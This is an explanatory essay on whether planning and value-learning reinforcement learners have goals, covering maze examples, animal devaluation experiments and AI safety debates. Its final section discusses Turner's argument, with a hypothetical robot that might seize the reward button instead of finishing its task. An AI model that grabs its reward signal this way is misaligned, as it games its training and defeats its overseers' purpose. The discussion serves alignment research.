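# Do model-based agents have world states as goals? Planning with world models compared with learned value functions

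## Learned values, world models and three senses of "goal"

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for using reward to train an agent, such as a program or a robot. At each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total over time. Some agents store estimates of how good situations and actions have proved. Others have a world model, which predicts how the world will change given the agent's action, and they choose actions by comparing the predicted results. Engineers describe both kinds of agent as having goals, such as stacking blocks or reaching the exit of a maze. Researchers disagree about whether this description is literally true of either kind.

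An agent can reliably reach an outcome by planning how to get there or by repeating what worked before. Whether that outcome is its goal, and whether the method matters, depend a good deal on how these two kinds of agent work. A maze with four boxes shows most of the difference between them.

### States, observations, rewards and values

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, describes how an agent and the world interact in a loop. At time $t$, the world outside the agent is in some state $w_t$, which includes facts such as where the walls stand and which box holds food. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, such as a camera frame or a smell, which may be noisy and usually leaves out most of the state. It keeps a running summary $z_t$ of its observations so far, and its policy is the rule that turns this summary into an action. The action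 changes the world, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats. Murphy explains that the summary matters because the same picture of a door, for example, could come from many different places, each of which may call for a different action.

Much of the theory drops these distinctions by assuming that the observation reveals the whole state. Then $s_t = o_t = w_t = z_t$, and the problem becomes a Markov decision process (MDP). This simplification is sensible for proving that an algorithm works, but bad for asking what an agent aims at, because an MDP cannot express the difference between aiming at how the world is and aiming at what the sensors report.

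The reward $r_t$ is a number, and the reward function $R(s,a)$ is the rule that determines this number when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the MDP picture, the environment sends the reward, while in one of Murphy's diagrams the agent computes it by comparing its internal summary with an internal goal. In both cases, the reward is a number that depends on a situation and is distinct from that situation.

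Rewards often come late, so an agent that looked only at the next one would do badly in any maze. What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so the shorter route is worth slightly more. Only the next reward counts when $\gamma = 0$, and all rewards count equally when $\gamma = 1$.

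The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected return from that state onwards. The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A value function is a learned estimate of either. In agents with separate parts for valuing and acting, the critic is the part that computes the value function. Unlike a reward, which the agent receives immediately, a value is a forecast of all the rewards still to come, and it can be wrong.

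The best possible action values obey a rule named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

The star marks the values of an agent that acts as well as possible from here on. $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, and $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over those next states, weighted by their probabilities, and $\max$ picks out the best action $a'$ available in the next state. An action's value is therefore its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar equation for an agent with any fixed policy.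 That equation averages over the actions the policy would take instead of taking the maximum.

Anyone who knows $p$ and $R$ can in principle solve the Bellman equation. An agent that knows neither can still learn the answer by trial and error. The standard method is one-step Q-learning. Each time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$, it revises one stored number:

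$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The term in brackets is an error, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted best stored value at the new state, minus the old estimate. The step size $\eta$ (eta), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error to correct. End states have value zero because no reward follows the end of an episode.

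The update does not use the probabilities $p$, so a Q-learner needs no knowledge of where its actions lead. It learns from one example at a time and can discard each example after the update. For problems small enough to fit in a table, the stored values converge to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. After training, the agent has a list of values and picks the action with the largest value in its current state. Such an agent is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it a policy or a value function to learn from experience, but no world model.

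### Two agents in a maze

Niv (2009) used a small maze to contrast stored values with planning in *The Neuroscience of Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for machine-learning researchers. The version here has the same layout but different numbers. A rat turns left to junction A or right to junction B, then turns left or right again and opens a box. At A, the left box is worth 0 and the right box is worth 4. At B, the left box is worth 2 and the right box is worth 3. The first turn earns no reward itself, and there is no discounting.

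A Q-learner that has run this maze for long enough stores six numbers.

| Place | Value of turning left | Value of turning right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 3 |
| Junction A | 0 | 4 |
| Junction B | 2 | 3 |

The values for the start come from the Bellman equation. Neither turn gives an immediate reward, so the value of turning left comes from the better of 0 and 4, and the value of turning right comes from the better of 2 and 3. The Q-learner therefore turns left, then right, and receives 4. Its table doesn't record what is in the box or that turning left leads to A.

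The other agent is a planner: at each choice it predicts and evaluates the consequences of its possible future actions. It stores a model, which Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide into three parts. There are transitions (left from the start leads to A), outcomes (the right-hand box at A holds cheese) and utilities (cheese is worth 4). The planner runs through all the two-step paths:

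- left, left: 0
- left, right: 4
- right, left: 2
- right, right: 3

The model-based agent takes the best of these routes, which is also the route the Q-learner takes. The two agents behave identically on every trip, so someone who only watched them in this maze could not tell which was which.

Now the cheese spoils, and its worth falls from 4 to 1. Both agents get to taste the spoiled cheese in a cage outside the maze, and then go back to the start. This is a test by outcome revaluation: the experimenter changes the worth of an outcome and checks whether behaviour changes before the agent relearns by acting. (Psychologists have long run it on real rats, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail.)

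The tasting changes one entry in the planner's model, setting the value of cheese to 1. When the planner recomputes at the start, the best outcome on the left is 1 (out of 0 and 1) and the best on the right is 3 (out of 2 and 3). It therefore turns right at once, even though nothing bad has ever happened to it in the maze.

The tasting does not change the Q-learner's table, so the agent goes back in with the same values as before. Its rule revises the value of an action in a place, and in the cage the agent was not at the start or at a junction and made no turn. Suppose the step size is 0.5 and the agent always takes the action with the larger stored value.

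| Trip | Choice at the start | Update for "left at the start" | Update for "right at A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left (4 against 3) | 4 + 0.5 × (0 + 4 − 4) = 4 | 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5 |
| 2 | left (4 against 3) | 4 + 0.5 × (0 + 2.5 − 4) = 3.25 | 2.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2.5) = 1.75 |
| 3 | left (3.25 against 3) | 3.25 + 0.5 × (0 + 1.75 − 3.25) = 2.5 | 1.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 1.75) = 1.375 |
| 4 | right (2.5 against 3) | none | none |

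The agent makes three more trips to the spoiled box before it switches. When it arrives at A on the first trip, the best stored value there is still 4, so the update for the start has no error to correct. The value at A falls later on that trip, but the value at the start doesn't fall until trip 2. In a maze with ten turns, the first turn wouldn't lose any value until trip 10. This is why Daw and colleagues write that stored values typically need several runs through the whole path, from decision to outcome, before they catch up with a change. The number of trips depends on the step size, but even with a step size of 1 the agent would make two more trips to the spoiled box.

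The planner passed the test because its model stored the cheese separately from its value. Daw and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually merges the two into a single function from states to rewards, and that they separate them to deal with changes in motivation. If a planner used the usual merged kind of model, with the entry "right at A: reward 4" and nothing about cheese, the tasting in the cage would not change that entry, and the planner would turn left again. Looking ahead is therefore not enough to pass the test. The agent also needs some record of what the outcome is, separate from how much reward it gives.

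### What agents use their models for

An agent counts as model-based if its designers built it with a world model, given or learned, that it uses for planning or training. These are quite different practices, which Murphy calls decision-time planning and background planning, respectively.

Decision-time planning is what the planner in the maze did. The agent looks ahead from where it is, takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens and plans again. The trouble is cost. An exhaustive search over $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions to depth $d$ takes time proportional to $(|\mathcal{S}| \times |\mathcal{A}|)^d$, which becomes hopeless after a few steps in any rich world. So designers cut the search short and put a learned value at the end of each branch. A common form of this, model predictive control, picks the sequence of actions from now to $d$ steps ahead that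 maximises

$$\hat{r}_t + \hat{r}_{t+1} + \dots + \hat{r}_{t+d} + \hat{V}$$

Each $\hat{r}$ is the average reward that the model predicts for one step of the plan. The last term, $\hat{V}$, is a learned estimate of the reward after the plan ends. An agent like this plans over the near future and relies on learned values for the rest.

In the maze, a mixed agent can plan one turn ahead and use learned values for the junctions, 4 for A and 3 for B. After tasting the spoiled cheese, it computes 4 for left and 3 for right, so it turns left. At A it looks one turn ahead, finds that the right-hand box is now worth 1 and the other 0, and takes the 1. With a step size of 0.5, the value of A then drops to 2.5, so the agent turns right on the next trip. It wastes one trip, compared with none for the full planner and three for the Q-learner. Daw and colleagues describe the pure cases as two ends of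 a spectrum, and this agent is in between.

In background planning, the model generates training data. The classic design is Dyna, from 1990. A Dyna agent acts on stored values like any Q-learner, but between real steps it also simulates steps with its model and applies the Q-learning update to them. *Model-Based RL*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, reproduces a textbook experiment with a maze of 47 squares and a reward of 1 at the exit. The agents differed only in the number of simulated updates per real step. All of them improved with practice, and those with more simulated updates improved faster. The agent with none was by far the slowest, even though the experimenters had tuned the settings for it.

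A Dyna agent chooses at a junction by looking up stored values, without looking ahead. It can still pass the revaluation test if its model stores the cheese and its worth separately and the agent has time to practise with the model in the cage. Three imagined steps are enough. One step from A to the spoiled cheese lowers the value of "right at A" to 2.5. Two steps from the start to A then lower "left at the start" to 3.25 and 2.875, just under the 3 on the other side. This makes it harder to use revaluation as the mark of a planner, because an agent can consult its model while choosing and still fail the test, or pass without consulting it then.

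Nearly all recent systems combine a model with a learned policy or value function. DreamerV3 trains a policy on trajectories that its world model imagines, then uses that policy to act. TD-MPC plans at every step and draws some of its candidate plans from a learned policy. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero combine tree search with learned values. Moerland and colleagues define model-based reinforcement learning as using a model and also storing a learned policy or value function for the whole problem. Under their definition, an agent that only plans does not count as a reinforcement learner.

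World models also differ in what they predict. Some predict the next observation in full, such as every pixel of the next frame. Murphy points out that this can make the model use capacity on details that are irrelevant to the task. Others predict only rewards, values, or latent variables, which are internal quantities that stand for something the agent does not directly observe. A planner whose model predicts only rewards and values still looks ahead, but its training does not require it to keep track of cheese as such.

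People now use the phrase "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) complains that it is applied to predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and networks that generate future observations and actions together. Zhu's own definition is broad. It covers anything a system has learned that represents how its surroundings are arranged, what condition they are in or how they change, as long as this helps the system to understand, predict or decide. On that definition, even a policy trained without an explicit model may contain one. A large language model may too, since the text it learns to continue is full of actions and their consequences. The label "model-free" therefore describes how an agent was built and doesn't rule out that it learned a world model during training.

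### Behavioural, represented and selected goals

A behavioural goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour keeps bringing about when circumstances change. An observer can test for one without looking inside the agent, for instance by walling off the corridor to A and opening a side passage to the same box. The result can depend on how long the observer watches. In the first trips after the cheese spoils, the Q-learner still goes to the right-hand box at A, whatever that box is worth. Over a few dozen trips, it comes to choose the best food in the maze, and it would do so again after most rearrangements, provided that it sometimes turns at random. A learner that always takes the turn with the higher learned value discovers losses but never looks for gains elsewhere. "That box" and "the most food" are therefore both fair descriptions of the Q-learner's behavioural goal, at different time scales.

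Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. If someone secretly moves the good food from A to B, a planner with an out-of-date model will go to A and find nothing, even though every turn it took was correct according to its model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason why behavioural tests alone are insufficient. An agent on a grid can miss the target square while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about where things are. To catch such cases, the study decodes the agent's internal map of the grid and judges its moves against that map.

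A represented goal is an outcome represented inside the agent, where the representation causes behaviour that leads to that outcome. The planner in the maze has a represented goal because it has an entry for cheese, and editing that entry changes its route. The Q-learner's value of 4 for "left at the start" also causes a left turn, but it represents an amount of expected return and would still be 4 if the box held water. A Q-learner with a table can therefore have a behavioural goal without a represented one. This is less clear when a large neural network replaces the table, because the network may have learned to represent the food. Finding out would require examining the network's internals.

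A selected goal is a represented goal that the agent or someone else can set or replace without relearning the policy, the values or the world model. The full planner allows this. If its utilities are changed to 1 for the left-hand box at B and 0 for everything else, it can use the same map to find the new route, which is right and then left. The Q-learner would have to start collecting experience again.

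Selected goals do not require planning. Murphy describes goal-conditioned policies, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which receive a description $g$ of the desired outcome as an input. In the simplest training scheme, the reward is 1 when the state matches $g$ and 0 otherwise. A network trained this way on all four boxes could take "left-hand box at B" as its input and output "turn right" in one pass, with no search and no designed world model. Conversely, an agent can plan elaborately towards a reward function that its designers fixed and that nothing in the agent can replace.

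Selecting a goal first also makes it possible to plan backward. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that brains reason backward from an active goal to an action, and that this is more tractable than projecting every available action forward. In the maze, the forward planner evaluated four paths. A backward planner starts at the left-hand box at B, finds that a left turn at B leads there, and then finds that a right turn at the start leads to B, which completes the plan. This requires a reverse model, which maps a state to the states and actions that could have come before it. Moerland and colleagues list reverse models as an established type, though much less common than forward models.

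### What the goal is a goal of

None of the three senses specifies whether the agent is pursuing a world state, an observation or a reward. In the ordinary maze, when the rat opens the right-hand box at A, there is cheese in front of it (a world state), it smells cheese (an observation), and it receives a reward of 4. Because these coincide on every trip, watching more ordinary trips can't show which one the rat is pursuing.

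To tell these goals apart, someone has to create situations where cheese, its smell and reward no longer occur together. An experimenter could pump the smell of cheese into an empty box, or install a switch that sets the reward to 10 without delivering any food. The planner's behavior then depends on which of its predictions it evaluates. If it scores predicted smells, it should head for the scented box. If it scores predicted reward, it should head for the switch. If it scores predicted states of the world by how much cheese they contain, it should do neither, as long as its model represents that the box is empty and the switch delivers no food.

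The last condition matters because every agent learns about the world through observations and can be wrong. A planner that goes to the scented box because its model wrongly predicts cheese there has made a mistake about the world, whereas one that goes there while its model correctly predicts an empty box has the smell as its goal. Both behave the same way on the first visit, so telling them apart requires either inspecting the model or seeing whether the agent returns after it has had the chance to learn that the box is empty.

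Many positions on whether agents have goals differ because they use "goal" in different senses. Someone who reserves the word for agents that respond to outcome revaluation requires a represented outcome, and will say that the Q-learner on its second trip to the spoiled cheese has no goal. Someone who counts any outcome that behaviour reliably produces will say that it has one, and may not care what is in its table. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that behavioural methods of measuring goals depend on prior definitions of "goal" and "agent", and that methods that probe a network's internals assume the network contains a goal. It proposes that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents. The founders of the field used "goal" in yet another sense. The reward hypothesis, which Murphy attributes to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that everything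 people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Murphy comments that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

Agreeing on one sense of "goal" would settle some of these disputes, but probably not all. Two people can both mean a represented goal, agree on every entry in the planner's model, and still disagree about whether the planner's goal is the cheese or the number stored beside it.

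## The view that only agents that plan have goals

Psychologists who study animal learning call an action "goal-directed" only if the animal performs it because it knows what the action causes and currently wants that result. A cue triggers a habit regardless of what the animal knows or wants, so the habit continues even when the animal no longer wants the result. By this standard, the planner in the maze has a goal, while the Q-learner has something more like a habit. Many neuroscientists, and some people in AI safety, have therefore equated goal-directed behaviour with model-based control and habit with model-free control.

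The view that only agents that plan have goals could be just a choice of words, but it is worth taking seriously because it predicts what rats and people do in experiments where planning and learned values should lead to different behaviour.

### What rats do when their food turns bad

According to an old theory of learning, food strengthens whatever response came just before it. On this view, a rat presses a lever because food followed earlier presses, and it doesn't need to remember what the food was. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this in two experiments. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and also received another kind for free. Adams and Dickinson then used illness to put one group off the food it had worked for and a control group off the free food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing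 it no longer delivered food.

In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been ill, and a later test found the two aversions about equally strong. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to bad food, because no food came. A rat with only a stored value for "press the lever" should have kept pressing as before, like the Q-learner that left the cage with its table unchanged. These rats must have kept some record of which food the lever produced.

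In 1982 Adams had some rats make 100 rewarded lever presses, and others 500, before he gave them an aversion to the pellets they had been earning. The aversion strongly reduced pressing in the rats with less practice but had little effect on the others, so only the less practised rats still seemed to be pressing to get the pellets. Daw, Niv and Dayan explain the shift by proposing that the brain runs both kinds of control and uses whichever is currently more reliable. A model becomes useful after little experience. Stored values need much more, but they eventually avoid the errors that a planner makes when its model is slightly wrong or it cuts its search short.

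Anthony Dickinson argued in 1985 that an animal forms a habit when it stops experiencing a link between how much it presses and how much it gets, which happens once it presses at a steady rate. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments suggesting that habits depend instead on how predictable the reward is. In one common procedure, about 360 rewarded presses produce a habit. In another, where the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, rats still responded to devaluation after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, so practice alone does not explain habits. The tone brought food only about half the time. When Bouton's group arranged for every tone to bring food, rats formed a habit, while rats with the same number of rewards but unpredictable tones did not. Habits can also revert to goal-directed action after a surprising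 reward or a change of surroundings, so the animal seems to retain its knowledge of what the lever does.

Passing the test isn't always a sign of planning, either. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, a lever press and a chain pull, for sugar water. After one bout of illness, the rats performed the second action less, but the first was unchanged. In a second experiment, letting rats taste the sugar water again after the illness reduced the first action but made no difference to the second. The researchers attribute the immediate drop in the second action to a simpler process, in which food-related cues become less motivating. The first action is better evidence for the planning account because it changed only once the rats had tasted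 the sugar water and found it unpleasant, much as the planner's route changed once tasting had corrected the entry for cheese.

### People use both kinds of control at once

Devaluing a food gives only one test of how a rat chooses. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a test that people could take hundreds of times, called the two-step task. Each trial starts with a choice between two symbols. One leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow screen 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse (the colours are for illustration). On the second screen, the person chooses between two options, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly, so people have to keep learning.

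Trials with an unlikely transition distinguish model-free learners from planners. Suppose someone picks the symbol that usually leads to green, lands on yellow, and wins. A model-free learner raises its value for the symbol it picked and becomes more likely to pick it again. A planner raises its estimate of winning from the yellow screen. If that estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while green stays at 0.5, the symbol it picked is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and the other is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the planner should switch even though its last choice won.

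Seventeen people did 201 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. Rewards made people repeat a choice, which the researchers could see clearly in 14 of the 17. The effect of a reward also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts, and this was clear in 10. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that mixes the two kinds of value:

$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}$$

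The median $w$ was 0.39. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, where researchers had thought activity reflected a purely model-free error signal, like the bracketed term in Q-learning. The signal there was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. Daw and colleagues concluded that the brain may not contain a separate model-free learner.

This makes it hard to sort whole agents into those with goals and those without. A typical participant would have had a goal to the extent of about 39%, which is an odd way to describe someone trying to win money. The view works better as a claim about particular processes within an agent.

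The figure of 39% also depends on the task, and a low score is weak evidence of whether somebody can plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) explains that the original version paid little extra for planning, so a person who could plan might not bother. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) used simulations to show that model-free strategies can look model-based under certain conditions. Conversely, people who misunderstand the instructions can look model-free, which is one of several criticisms collected in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025). In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), neither brain-damaged patients nor healthy controls showed any evidence of planning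 on the two-step task, although a board game showed that some of the patients looked less far ahead.

### Two tic-tac-toe players

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi wrote a short post, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, about the psychologists' distinction, which he had come across in a reinforcement learning textbook. He wanted a clearer account of goal-directedness so that he could judge an argument by Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, that useful and possibly superintelligent agents need not be goal-directed.

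Shimi took his main example from Shah. One tic-tac-toe player uses minimax, which searches every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and picks the move with the best outcome against the best replies. The other looks up its move for each position in a giant table. The two play exactly alike, but the minimax player seems more goal-driven. Shimi saw the same contrast between the planning rat and the rat with stored values. If someone changed the rules so that three in a row loses, the minimax player could use the new rule in its search and play well at once, while the table player would keep completing rows.

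Shimi wrote that the two ideas seemed linked, but that he did not know whether they were the same. A table of moves resembles a habit if it came from learning, but someone might instead have filled it with any moves at all. Shah's other examples of behaviour without a goal included a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". These are hard to call habits, since a habit is at least suited to the circumstances that produced it.

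Shah replied in the comments that model-based agents are typically goal-directed, because they search for a course of action that achieves high reward. But he thought powerful model-free agents usually are too. His examples were OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, and AlphaZero with its tree search switched off. (AlphaZero is the weakest example, because its network learned by imitating the results of tree search.) He added that model-free and model-based methods often reach similar performance, though model-free methods need more experience. He saw a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed cognition.

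Shah's game-playing agents have behavioural goals, and someone who reserves the word "goal" for represented goals can accept everything he says about how they play. But his examples still make the view harder to defend. A lookup table for StarCraft II would be impossibly large, so AlphaStar's network has to respond sensibly to positions it has never encountered, which is much of what planning was supposed to provide. The network might do this by planning internally, as later studies suggest some model-free networks do, but then "model-based" would no longer describe how engineers built the agent.

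Shah's other, much simpler counterexample was an agent that solves any maze without loops by keeping its right hand on the wall. He found it hard to see a model anywhere in such an agent. Shimi answered that an agent with the rule hard-coded needs no model, but one that learned the rule presumably inferred it from a model of what mazes are like. Shah said he meant the hard-coded agent, which still seemed somewhat goal-directed to him.

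This argument has some merit, because the wall-follower gets out of mazes it has never seen, including ones where the Q-learner's table would be useless. But if there is a trap outside the exit, the wall-follower will walk into it, no matter how it is told about the trap. If it starts beside a free-standing block in a maze with loops, it will circle the block forever. It reliably produces one outcome across a wide range of mazes, but it doesn't respond to whether the outcome is good or the method is working. Whether to call it "somewhat goal-directed" depends on how much weight one puts on that range, which doesn't count at all under the psychologists' definition.

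### Would the agent act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The definition doesn't mention planning. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

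Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of an icy row of three squares and chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this will choose left. If instead the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, it should also choose left, to slide right.

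The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. If it stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese, and if it keeps adapting, it cared about the position for its own sake. In principle, an experimenter can run this test on any system whose surroundings she can alter, without examining its internal workings.

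The result depends on how the mouse finds out about a change. Kenton and colleagues allow it to learn from repeated trials, which a model-free learner can also do. If turning left at the start of the maze began to lead to junction B, the Q-learner would eventually change its turns, provided that it sometimes explores. It therefore passes if learning counts, but fails if its designers freeze the table after training. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. In their account, the training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally is not. Similarly, they count a thermostat together with its designers as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. If a heater started cooling the room, the thermostat would go on switching it on in the cold, but designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat.

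A planner with a frozen world model would also keep using its old map after the corridors changed. Both agents fail if their learning is frozen and pass if it continues, so the test favours planners less than it may seem to. Planning reduces the amount of experience needed to adapt. The planner needs one look at the new corridors, while the Q-learner may need many trips. This difference fits Shah's spectrum better than a two-way division. The definition is also a poor guide to deployed systems that have stopped learning, because it attributes much of their goal-directedness to a training process that is over. Not all frozen policies fail, since some can still adapt if training taught them to notice a change and respond to it.

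Under this definition, one program can count as two agents. In an actor-critic system, the actor picks the action to which the critic gives the highest value. Kenton and colleagues find that the critic adapts to changes in how the world produces reward, while the actor adapts only to the critic's estimates. A diagram that treats the critic as the sole agent would wrongly imply that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Treating the actor and critic as a single agent gives the expected answer, that the system tries to influence both the state and the reward. So whether a system that learns values is aiming at anything in the world can depend on which of its parts count as the agent.

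### An agent that stores where it will end up

The successor representation, an idea due to the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, sits between stored values and planning. An agent of this kind stores how often it expects to visit each future state, and keeps the reward of each state separately. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) gives the definition:

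$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{I}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the agent is in state $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, so $M(s,s')$ is the expected number of discounted visits to $s'$ after starting in $s$ and following the current policy. If rewards depend only on the state, the value of a state is then a weighted sum:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

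The agent can learn $M$ in a model-free way, as *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (2023) points out. It never needs to look ahead step by step, because after each real step it moves one row of the table towards the state just visited plus the discounted row for the next state, much as Q-learning updates a value.

In the maze, the agent can keep one row for each turn. The following are its rows for the start after training, and the heading shows what each box is worth.

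| Turn at the start | Left box at A (0) | Right box at A (4) | Left box at B (2) | Right box at B (3) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

As soon as the agent tastes the spoiled cheese, the value of turning left falls to 1, and the agent turns right on its next trip. It passes the revaluation test as fast as the planner does.

The next change restores the cheese to 4 and swaps the two right-hand passages, so that the one at A leads to the box worth 3 and the one at B leads to the cheese. Each agent is placed at the junctions until it has learned the new passages, and is then returned to the start. The planner combines what it already knew about the first turn with what it has learned about the passages, so it turns right twice and gets 4. The other agent has correct rows for the junctions, but its rows for the start are unchanged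 because it has not left the start since the swap. It turns left and gets 3. With a step size of 0.5, repeated trips lower the value of turning left to 3.5, 3.25 and 3.125, but never below the 3 stored for turning right, so the agent will never find the cheese unless it explores.

The agent also fails with some changed rewards that the full planner can handle. If the left-hand box at B becomes worth 1 and everything else 0, both rows give 0, because the old policy never ended in that box. The successor representation therefore allows only a limited kind of selected goal. It still has a represented goal, because it records the cheese separately from the cheese's worth, and editing that worth changes the agent's route.

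This means that sensitivity to devaluation does not imply planning. An agent can know what its actions lead to, act on the current value of those outcomes, and satisfy the psychologists' definition fairly well without searching through possible futures. $M$ could be called a world model because it predicts states, but it predicts them only for the agent's existing policy, and calling it a model would make the view that only planners have goals much weaker.

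Older evidence for planning has the same problem. Rats that explored a maze without food quickly caught up with rewarded rats once food appeared, and the psychologist Edward Tolman took such results as evidence that the rats had learned a map. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) proposes an explanation based on stored expectations of future states. A better test changes transitions as well as rewards. In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024), people first learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later parts, with either the rewards or the third images swapped, and chose between the two starting images. A full planner should adapt to both changes, but a simple successor representation should adapt only to the swapped rewards.

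### Are habits really model-free?

Some cognitive scientists also reject the claim that a model-free learner has habits. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) objects that a habit, in the psychologists' sense, persists whatever its outcome is worth, while model-free learning depends entirely on the rewards that actions bring. It adds that model-free learning may be one way in which habits develop, but that the two are not the same thing. *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* (2025) says that the empirical evidence linking model-free learning to habits is limited.

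Planners can also look habitual if they plan a whole sequence of actions and then carry it out without checking what happens along the way. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) finds that model-free learning best explains one habit-like pattern in people's choices, while another fits model-based selection of whole sequences better.

If habit is just repetition, the Q-learner no longer looks habitual. Its wasted trips to the spoiled cheese looked like habit, but what it found there changed its values until it went elsewhere. An agent that only repeated its past actions would have become more likely to turn left each time. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) models people's choices with a habit component that only repeats past actions, regardless of their value. The part of the model that learns from reward is the goal-directed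 one.

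## The view that planning agents aim at reward or its estimate

Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learner as an agent that tries to maximise reward. If that were true, the planner in the maze would aim for the number stored beside the cheese, and every other agent that learned from reward would likewise aim for its reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner believed something like this throughout his PhD on reinforcement learning theory, then decided it was wrong about most trained networks. His critics replied that it is at least true of planners. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how a planner scores a future when it stops looking ahead.

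### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Turner mainly had in mind policy-gradient training, which involves no planning. The agent acts, adds up its return $G$, and changes the weights $\theta$ (theta) of its policy network. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The term after $G$ is the direction of change that makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. The return scales the step in that direction, and a negative return reverses it. The policy network need not receive the return as an input. After training, an engineer can delete the reward function and the agent will act exactly as before.

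Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a network without having to become the network's goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The update strengthens the computations active at those moments, which recognise trash and move the arm. If the robot later learns that the button produces reward, Turner sees no particular reason for it to seize the button, because training has not strengthened any computation that aims at reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward, and he expects that the robot would not meet this condition.

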